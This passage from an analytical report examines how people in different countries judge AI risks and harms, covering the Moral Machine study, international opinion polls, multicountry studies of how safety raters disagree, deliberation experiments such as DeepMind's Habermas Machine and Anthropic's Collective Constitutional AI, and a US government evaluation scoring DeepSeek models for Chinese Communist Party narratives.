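In September 2026 the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". They still disagreed sharply about rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November at which Trump opposed global regulation and Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

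The most specific claim about what they agreed there was a spoken one from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

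The missing detail matters because "involved" can mean very different things. An officer might approve every strike after looking at the target, or switch on a system in the morning and let it choose targets all day. Both governments could truthfully say that a human was involved in either case, and no inspector could find them in breach. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' written accounts of the meeting include this. That agreement covers much less, but it specifies a single decision and who must make it, although neither country has offered to let the other check compliance.

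## Surveys and rating studies across cultures

Government documents record officials' commitments, but the public may see the risks differently. Researchers can find out by polling people about AI in general, or by showing them particular AI outputs and asking which are harmful. Researchers have found differences between countries with both methods, but it is much harder to establish how large those differences are and whether they come from different values.

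### The Moral Machine

The largest study of moral judgements about machines began in 2016, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not stop and asked whom it should hit. For example, the car might kill three elderly pedestrians if it stayed on course or one child if it swerved. The dilemmas varied nine features, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people in danger, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature influenced the choice.

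In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The site had collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026). The countries fell into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. People in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old than people in the other two.

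The clusters can make countries' values look more opposed than they are. On number, age and status, every ranked country leaned the same way, and the countries differed only in how strongly. Ng and Kasneci use a scale on which the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1, so even a small spread is stretched to fill the whole scale. On saving the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0, although Japanese participants also preferred, on balance, to save more people.

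A more basic weakness is that the sample was self-selected. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that most visitors were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Millions of such visitors give a precise estimate of the views of people like them, but a poor estimate of a whole country's views. Some of the differences between countries may reflect who in each place came across the site.

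Critics also objected to the dilemmas. A real car has no information about a pedestrian's social status or exactly who will die, and the website forced visitors to pick a victim. In a 2020 study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat everyone equally, and most did. The original answers therefore reflect whom people would favour if they had to choose more than whom they think a car should favour.

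A popular preference also cannot settle what a rule should be. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing victims by age or sex. Most participants wanted to save the young, so the commission's rule departs from a common intuition, but the commission could answer that a rule against discrimination is meant to override such preferences.

### What people tell pollsters about AI

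Polling firms use more careful samples and ask about AI more directly, but the results of two large surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 seem to conflict. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported for Gallup that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though Western countries were very worried. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) noted that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37. The Pew Research Center also surveyed 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

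The surveys asked about different things, and a person can be hopeful about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. The answer options also affect the results. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center let people say that they were equally concerned and excited. A median of 42 percent chose that answer, while 34 percent were more concerned and 16 percent were more excited. Without the middle option, the largest group would have had to choose between concern and excitement, and either answer could have come out ahead.

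The most detailed comparison of attitudes to risk comes from the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. They surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The results, in KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), vary much more on some questions than on others:

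| Share of people who | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| are at least moderately concerned about AI's risks | 67% (China) | 87% (Greece) |
| think the benefits outweigh the risks | 30% (Australia) | 74% (Nigeria) |
| think AI regulation is needed | 48% (India) | 86% (Finland) |
| think current rules and safeguards are adequate | 23% (Finland, Japan, New Zealand) | 73% (India) |

Concern about the risks varies least. In nearly every country the top worry is cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, although job loss ranks first or ties for first in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. People disagree far more about whether the benefits are worth the risks. The optimists resemble the hypothetical audit's Country C, which accepted the flags but wanted the benefits. So this disagreement may be more about how to weigh the harms and how much risk to tolerate than about which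 harms count.

The similarity in concern may be partly an artefact, because the figure combines people who are concerned "to a moderate extent" with those concerned "to a very large extent". Two countries could both score 80 percent even if most of the concerned people were moderately concerned in one and very concerned in the other. People in different countries also use rating scales differently, and some are more inclined to agree or to choose the ends of the scale.

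The public also ranks harms differently from lawmakers. In every country, either bias or environmental damage comes last among 13 concerns, though 68 percent of people are still at least moderately concerned about bias. Yet the Chinese standard and the EU's AI Act both treat discrimination prominently, and American politicians are divided over it. KPMG suggests that people may not know how AI systems can pick up bias from their data, which would mean that governments and citizens differ partly over facts.

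Respondents knew even less about regulation. Only 17 percent knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, yet 43 percent considered the existing rules adequate. At least about a quarter of respondents must therefore have approved of rules they didn't know existed. Their answers probably reflect trust in government more than judgement about AI, and the study finds that people who trust AI tend to think the rules adequate.

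Attitudes can also change quickly. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71 to 44 percent in Brazil and from 72 to 55 percent in India. Brazil's 27-point drop is more than half the gap between Nigeria and Australia. Deep cultural values seldom change that fast, but news and experience with AI tools can shift attitudes in that time, so today's differences between countries may not last.

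Surveys also ask whom people trust to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 figures, as reported in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), 55 percent trusted their own country to do so and 53 percent trusted the EU. Forty-eight percent had little or no trust in the United States, and 60 percent had little or no trust in China. These averages hide differences between countries. Pew's 2026 survey of more than 50,000 people found that people in several places, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, trust China more than the United States, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). An audit run from Washington, Brussels or Beijing would therefore start with more credibility in some countries than in others, regardless of the quality of its tests.

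### Who rates an output as harmful

People's general opinions about AI are not enough to tell whether they would flag the same chatbot answer. That requires ratings of the same material by people from different places, which few datasets contain. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and their demographics, such as age and gender. Of 1,062 candidate records, eight qualified. This ratio overstates how rare such datasets are, because a keyword search brings in many irrelevant papers, but they are still scarce.

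Saakyan and colleagues grouped the raters using a map based on the World Values Survey, which for decades has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and tolerance. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions account for over 70 percent of the variation in answers between countries. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and a say in decisions. Countries close together on the map form cultural zones, but these don't always follow geography, and the Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin American zone.

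A simple comparison of averages would be misleading, because one country's raters might be younger than another's, or might have seen worse material. Saakyan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + strictness of the rater + severity of the item + effect of the rater's group + unexplained remainder

They first fitted the model with age, gender and, where available, ethnicity as the groups. Then they added cultural zone and tested whether the predictions improved by more than chance would explain. They also measured how much of the variation in raters' strictness the zones accounted for.

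| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Cut in rater variance from adding cultural zone | Items that only one quadrant would call unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | None | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 18.5% | Not comparable |
| PRISM | Their own chats with AI models | 1,303 | 1.1% | Not comparable |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
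| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (not significant) | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
| D3 | Possibly offensive comments | 4,309 | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Possible hate speech | 1,039 | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,416 | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. It may not have helped in NLPositionality because 97 percent of the raters came from a single zone. In DIVE, everyone lived in the United States or Britain, and their ethnicity may already have provided much of the information that their country of birth would add.

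However, where raters come from predicts very little about how strict they will be. Adding the zones cut the variance between raters by only 4.64 percent on average, and without CulturalFrames the average over the other seven datasets would be about 2.7 percent. CulturalFrames also gave raters from each culture their own set of images, which makes it harder to separate differences between raters from differences between images. Demographics alone and culture alone each explained roughly 5 percent of the variance.

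The 4.64 percent figure covers only differences in general strictness, so it does not capture all cultural disagreement. If raters in one zone flagged insults to religion and raters in another flagged an equal number of insults to gay people, the model would show no difference between the zones, even though they flagged entirely different items.

### Items that only one group would flag

In a separate analysis, Saakyan and colleagues looked for such items by dividing the map into four quadrants, such as secular countries with self-expression values, and estimating the probability that most people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. They counted only quadrants with at least three votes. They called an item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that exactly one quadrant would flag it.

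One example is an online comment that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries considered it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. The calculation starts by assuming that every possible rate of objection is equally likely, then updates on the votes. The resulting probability that most people would object is 0.98 for the traditional quadrant and 0.002 for the secular one. The chance that most people would object in the traditional quadrant but not in the secular one is therefore 0.98 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

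Roughly 10 percent of items met the definition, which uses a cut-off of 0.5. The share fell to about 3 percent at a cut-off of 0.7 and to 0.4 percent at 0.9. Chance probably produces some of the 10 percent. If two groups of three raters came from the same population, and that population was evenly split over an item, their votes would still differ enough to pass the 0.5 cut-off about 22 percent of the time and the 0.7 cut-off about 3 percent. Most items divide people less evenly, so the overall share of false alarms should be lower. Randomly shuffling the raters among the quadrants and recounting would give an estimate of that share.

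A strict cut-off has the opposite fault, because it can miss even complete disagreement between small groups. If all three raters in one group flag an item and all three in another pass it, the score is only 0.88, which is below the 0.9 cut-off. The true share could be well below 10 percent, but 0.4 percent is probably too low.

Across DIVE, DICES-990 and D3, 481 of the 738 sensitive items drew objections only from raters from traditional countries with survival values, such as India. A company that recruits raters only in secular, self-expression countries would mark most of the 738 items safe without learning that raters elsewhere objected.

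Saakyan and colleagues call this a false negative. Doing so is a value choice, because it counts an item as unsafe whenever most people in one quadrant would object. A secular reader could reply that criticism of the Catholic Church is legitimate speech and that removing it would be the error. The votes show that the two groups judged the comment differently, but calling it unsafe means accepting one group's judgment over the other's.

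### Disagreement within a country

Comparing quadrants or countries can make each one look more united than it is. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about everyday situations in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner might wait for the host to begin, or eat while the food is hot. Participants chose what they would do and what would be socially appropriate, giving 4,098 judgements on 63 scenarios.

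They agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in groups they know well and apply simpler rules to foreigners. An American may think that everyone in India waits for the host, while an Indian knows families that do and families that don't. Alternatively, visitors may feel obliged to follow whatever custom the scenario mentions, which would produce agreement even among people with no view about the country.

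The study concerns manners, not safety, and 200 people recruited online cannot represent five countries. Still, it suggests a risk in using outsiders to define a culture's norms. If an auditor asked foreigners what Brazilians find harmful, their answers might be more consistent than the Brazilians' own, and the auditor could mistake that consistency for accuracy.

### Language models as substitute raters

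Recruiting people in dozens of countries is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to do the rating instead. In principle, they could tell it to answer as someone from a given culture would. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from three datasets. They trained two small models on some of the human verdicts and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to imitate each quadrant. On two of the datasets, the models did better than simply calling everything unsafe. On D3, the only dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, they did not consistently do better.

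Borah and colleagues found that models often picked the answer most people had chosen, but were poor at predicting which scenarios divided people. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. Telling a model to assume a participant's country, age and gender did not reliably help.

Ng and Kasneci adapted the Moral Machine's dilemmas for robots that must decide whom to help first. They collected 57,600 decisions from four models, using English for the United States, Spanish for Mexico, Chinese for China and Japanese for Japan. The models' choices followed the differences between countries nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Often a model helped the larger group every time, so its choices did not differ between countries. But the benchmark relies on the Moral Machine's unrepresentative sample,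 so a model that departs from it may still reflect Japanese views accurately.

These studies mostly used small or older models, and stronger ones may do better. Developers would still need to check a stronger model against real raters, especially in places where few ratings exist, so they would still have to recruit people there. A developer with a limited budget could use a model to choose which items to send to raters around the world. This looks promising because one of the small models that Saakyan and colleagues trained was somewhat better than the trivial strategy at telling culturally sensitive items from ones that every quadrant considered safe.

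### From different ratings to different values

Raters in two countries can disagree about an output without holding different values. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates people's beliefs, values and norms from their behaviour. Rating an output is a behaviour, and several things besides values can influence it.

Words for "safe" may differ in meaning between languages. A rater asked whether an answer is *anquan*, for example, may have more in mind than one asked whether it is "safe". Researchers can test for this by having bilingual people rate the same items in both languages. CREHate offers a rough check because its raters came from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, where English is widely used. Culture explained only about 1 percent of the rater variance in CREHate. This could mean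 that language causes much of the difference found elsewhere, or that these five countries are more alike.

Raters may also lack context. One post in CREHate sends best wishes to Uganda for "Fighting back against violent homosexuality & the grooming". Eleven of 15 raters in the secular, self-expression quadrant called it hateful, but only one of five in the secular, survival quadrant did. A reader has to know that "grooming" is a common slur against gay people to recognise the hostility. Some of the four who did not call it hateful may have approved of the message, and others may not have recognised the hostility.

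Careless raters are a separate problem, because someone who clicks "not harmful" on everything to finish sooner looks the same in the data as someone with a tolerant outlook. If low pay or poor instructions make this more common in one country, the data will show a cultural difference that does not exist. DIVE included attention checks, and Saakyan and colleagues removed raters whom the dataset had marked for exclusion. They also dropped "unsure" answers from several datasets, which removes some confused ratings but also some from people who had real doubts. They acknowledge that socio-economic conditions may affect the reliability of the data.

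Finally, people with the same values may hold different factual beliefs. Two raters may both want to prevent violence, but only one may live in a city where an insult to a religion has started a riot. They would rate the insult differently because they expect different consequences. To test whether a disagreement is factual, researchers could ask raters for their reasons, give everyone the same evidence about the consequences, and collect the ratings again. Disagreement that disappeared would have been factual, as Boyd and Railton would predict for most moral disputes.

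The meta-analysis includes one indirect test of whether values explain the differences in ratings. If values fully explained them, a country's scores on the two value dimensions should predict its ratings about as well as its cultural zone does. In most datasets the zones predicted better, and in PRISM only the zones helped. A zone also reflects shared religion, history and level of wealth, which could each affect ratings independently of values. But two dimensions may be too crude to capture the relevant values. Also, in D3, by far the largest dataset, the four value quadrants did slightly better than the zones. Values probably explain part of the difference, but these data can't show how much.

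### Averages and full distributions

Most developers reduce an item's ratings to a single label, usually the majority verdict or an average, which can hide disagreement between groups. Five of the 13 raters objected to the comment about the Catholic Church, and they made up one whole group, but the majority label is "not offensive". The label would be the same if the five objectors had been scattered across both groups and the comment were merely borderline everywhere.

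The label also depends on whom the developer recruited. With eight secular raters and 12 traditional ones who voted as the actual raters did, 12 of 20 would object and the comment would be labelled offensive, even though neither the comment nor anyone's opinion of it had changed. An auditor who reports only the label has therefore decided whose views count, perhaps without noticing.

Reporting the full distribution of ratings for each group makes that decision visible. Country B in the hypothetical audit could then see how its own citizens rated each answer, and auditors could see which groups have too few raters for a firm verdict and recruit more people from them.

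Someone still has to choose how to group the raters. Grouping them by country would hide disagreement between regions, religions or generations within a country, and grouping them by every combination of these would leave too few raters in each group. A distribution of ratings also doesn't give a single chatbot one rule to follow, and the formal results on combining preferences apply to whatever rule its developer chooses.

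A distribution also gives equal weight to people who would bear the harm and people who would not. Gay people are a minority everywhere, so even a representative sample of a country would consist mostly of raters whom the post about Uganda does not threaten. If most of them see nothing wrong with it, an auditor learns about public opinion there, but not how dangerous the post is to gay people. Researchers could study whether such posts lead to attacks, and could report gay raters' judgments separately. How much weight to give those judgments remains a value choice.

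## Experiments in which people try to reach agreement

The surveys and rating studies above record what people think on their own, often about questions they have had little reason to consider. They might disagree less after hearing one another's reasons. Researchers have tested this in discussions of AI and other public questions, but they have counted three different outcomes as success, and showing one does not establish the others. People may change their views and so disagree less. They may accept a common text, even if each would have written a different one. Or they may accept a procedure as a fair way to decide while disagreeing as much as before.

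### An AI mediator in Britain

The best-known experiment used the "Habermas Machine", built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. The groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round had four steps:

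1. Every participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts, which the participants then rank themselves.
4. The participants criticise the winning statement, the machine revises it, and they vote again.

The participants never talk to one another. They deal only with the mediator, as parties sometimes do in labour or divorce disputes.

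Tessler and colleagues tested whether people accepted the machine's statements by comparing them with statements from human mediators. In each of 75 groups, they trained one member as a mediator and promised that person a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. However, the human mediators were amateurs, and outside raters saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions.

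The experiment also measured whether people changed their views, using the margin between the two sides. A group of five split four to one scored 60 points. The margin grew by about eight points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes the margin by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. In the first batch of groups, unanimity rose from 23 to 39 percent. Yet in 60 percent of rounds, participants reported that their own view had not changed.

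In another 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and the margin stayed the same. Exposure to the other side was therefore not enough. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds that the human mediators won, so the convergence may have come from having a well-drafted common statement rather than from having an AI draft it.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easing asylum rules from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. Disputes between governments about AI probably resemble the dispute over Brexit more than the one over prison numbers, because the parties have already taken public positions and see them as part of their identity.

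The majority grew more often than the minority, in about 30 percent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 percent, although the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their numbers warranted. A small country might reasonably want to know whether a process like this would bring others closer to its position or mainly persuade it to give way.

The machine in these experiments ran on versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and a current model might write better statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to extend the method to thousands of people but does not report a new experiment.

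### Discussion within countries and between them

The Habermas Machine gave participants no information about the subject. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed. It therefore can't show whether better evidence reduces disagreement. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is a better test. Organisers poll a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups that can question competing experts. Then they poll the participants again.

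There is some evidence that deliberation narrows political divisions within a country. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reanalysed four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They covered 65 proposals, about half on chatbots and the rest on taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The change is modest, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

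Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans talk one-to-one with an AI model, either about the same subjects or, as a control, about travel. The discussions of those subjects moved average opinion in much the same direction as the polls had. But the partisan gap did not shrink, and views became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the control group.

The chatbot questions came from a forum that Stanford University ran with Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, while a control group of 1,108 only filled in the surveys. The forum measured changes in views but did not ask anyone to accept a common text. Each country's participants deliberated separately in their own language.

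The countries can still be compared. The table gives average support before and after discussion for three of the proposals:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise answers | 7.0 → 6.7 | 4.0 → 3.9 | 5.7 → 5.9 | 5.2 → 5.1 |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 5.6 → 5.6 | 5.2 → 4.8 | 4.8 → 5.6 | 5.1 → 4.9 |
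| Chatbots should offer friendship only, not romance | 7.7 → 8.0 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 7.5 → 7.6 |

The countries moved closer together on romance, but Brazil and Germany remained nearly three points apart on personal data. On humanlike chatbots, Germans became less favourable and Spaniards more favourable, which reversed the order of the two countries and doubled the gap between them. The gap between the most and least favourable countries narrowed on 17 of the 26 proposals with average scores and widened on nine. The average gap fell from 1.05 to 0.97 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

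The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points in the other three countries. If ignorance of such facts had caused most of the differences between countries, a shared briefing should have narrowed them more. But a weekend is short, and the briefing may not have covered the facts that mattered most to each country.

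Stanford has since held further forums, including one in November 2025 in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. This agreement is useful because it allows people with different norms to use the same product.

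Another pair of forums, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians, were about wearable AI devices such as smart glasses. The lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that both groups wanted users to control when a device collects data. But the Americans preferred to leave the use of these devices in public places to individuals, while the Indians slightly preferred to have the government decide.

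### Texts assembled from separate answers

AI companies have also gathered public views without holding a discussion. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 of 1,127 statements. They turned the most widely supported of these into a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a model.

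Software first sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement with 95 percent support in the large group and 70 percent in the small one has 87 percent support overall but scores 0.67. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, even though the first has slightly more support overall.

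*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it was stricter than that, since a statement needed the support of at least 72 percent of each group to pass. This rule protects only the groups that the software finds. A religious minority whose members mostly vote like everyone else could not block the one statement that offends them.

Huang and colleagues compared the resulting model with an otherwise identical one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it was less biased on all nine dimensions of a standard test and performed about as well in mathematics and language.

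It is unclear whether the experiment reduced disagreement, because nobody measured participants' views before and after or asked them to approve the finished text. Participants largely agreed from the start, with agreement exceeding disagreement by 75 percentage points on the typical statement. But the organisers then used a scoring rule that removed the most divisive statements, and they left the model to handle conflicts between the remaining principles. People who want a chatbot to be honest and kind may still disagree about what it should tell a dying patient.

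OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covered more countries. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to sensitive prompts. A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

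The 80 percent figure measures how well individual preferences match a company's rules, which is not one of the three outcomes. It may also be too high, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences and may not have relied on the Spec alone. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt, postpone or reject, and did not check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

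### Who chose the questions, the people and the rule

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* that projects like these can fall short of democratic legitimacy, even though they consult more people than a developer would alone. Their organisers have to decide what counts as a value, whose values to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them. Each decision needs a justification, such as a theory of democracy or of fairness. In a talk, Kasirzadeh said organisers often leave that justification implicit, and warned of "pluralistic washings", in which they gather some varied opinions without addressing the harder questions.

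The choice of countries and questions supports this criticism. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. Six companies backed the later forum, and its guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Someone who thinks companies should not build such agents yet would have had trouble saying so in response to those questions. Sponsors do not have to set the agenda, though. Stanford took the proposals for the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, from the Colorado AI law that a White House order would attack two months later.

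Participants are also a selected group. Anthropic's exercise excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Stanford's pollsters approached about 16,000 people for the 2023 forum, of whom a third expressed interest and fewer than a tenth took part. Statistical weighting can correct for age or education, but probably not for a willingness to spend a weekend listening to strangers. Dropouts can add to the problem. In an Indian poll described in Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, only 271 of the 570 people in the discussion and control groups completed the final survey.

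Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for combining rankings has every desirable property, so somebody has to choose which rule to use. In these experiments, the organizers made that choice rather than the participants. DeepMind's researchers used a ranked-choice vote, Huang and colleagues multiplied the support of two groups, and OpenAI relied on internal review.

Huang and colleagues can reasonably reply that they listed their subjective decisions and published their data, so critics can rerun the selection under a different rule. They also argue that people who disagree about principles may accept the result of a fair process, and every participant could vote and propose statements. The realistic alternative was a constitution written entirely by Anthropic. The Habermas Machine's designers say that its statements are proposals for people to amend or reject, not binding policy.

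This reply succeeds if a company claims only that the projects made it better informed than it would have been working alone. It is weaker if the company presents the result as public consent. The company would need that consent to fill the justificatory gap that Steingrüber and Baum describe. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, suggests the stricter test of whether the people affected can contest and revise the categories and rules or merely supply data. Anthropic's participants had a little of that power because they could add statements to the agenda. OpenAI's participants could explain their rankings and propose criteria for judging answers, but the company decided what to do with their input.

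### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Acceptance of a procedure is the most relevant of the three outcomes to societies whose values will keep differing, but it has the least evidence behind it. Participants in the 2023 forum rated the event at least 8 out of 10, and users of the Habermas Machine almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. But people can enjoy a discussion without being willing to follow its result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities, and average satisfaction was 4.5 whether or not an AI facilitator took part.

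People are more wary when asked about real decisions. In a survey of about 1,000 people by the Collective Intelligence Project, 13.5 percent would base new rules on common ground identified by AI. Nearly two-thirds said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than humans. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes saving people time by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, but only 27 percent of those surveyed would let an AI represent their arguments.

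A mediator designed to maximise endorsement may also conceal the disagreements that a procedure has to deal with. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by a critic named Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record what its members still dispute, and that people may endorse a statement because the process was fair. The experiment asked participants separately whether they agreed with each statement and how good they found its argument. But two people can agree with a statement that describes their dispute and still want opposite decisions. None of these studies tested whether people accept a procedure, which would mean binding a group to a decision that some members opposed, then checking whether they kept to it.

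Governments are a harder case. Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, so the results do not cover a state that rejects the procedure. Participants were also free to change their minds, whereas diplomats have instructions and must defend any concession at home. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues mention treaty texts as a speculative use of AI mediation and say the parties would first have to agree to use it. They also doubt whether people would deliberate in good faith when the stakes are real. The machine's revisions gave extra weight to the minority, so a government that understood this could gain by exaggerating its objections.

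Two governments that reject each other's standing would fail to agree even earlier, before drafting began. A mediator has to know whose opinions to collect and how many votes each party has, and China and Taiwan, for example, would dispute both. Either side might also distrust a mediator trained by a company in a rival country.

Organisers could consult citizens instead of governments. In all four countries of the 2023 forum, most participants opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users, so a common rule on this looks feasible. But those four countries hold competitive elections, which gives politicians some reason to listen. In a country where criticising the government is dangerous, organisers would first have to confirm that people could speak freely. Otherwise they could not tell whether participants had changed their minds or were only being careful.

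## What audits of AI models and companies have settled

Auditors need access to a model or a company, but unlike the experiments above, they don't need participants who are willing to talk, so they can sometimes collect evidence where governments refuse to negotiate. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking its makers. American officials have done this with Chinese models, and the results are a good test of how much a measurement can settle when the two sides disagree about politics.

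### Scoring Chinese models for party narratives

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI's tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems.

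In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluation mostly covered skills such as programming, but part of it was about politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

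CAISI asks each model a fixed set of questions and checks the answers against a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of talking points its answers endorse, averaged across questions. An answer that endorses one of a question's four talking points scores 25 percent. A grader, human or machine, has to decide whether an answer endorses a talking point or merely reports it. "Taiwan is part of China" is an endorsement and "Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China" is a report, but many answers fall between the two.

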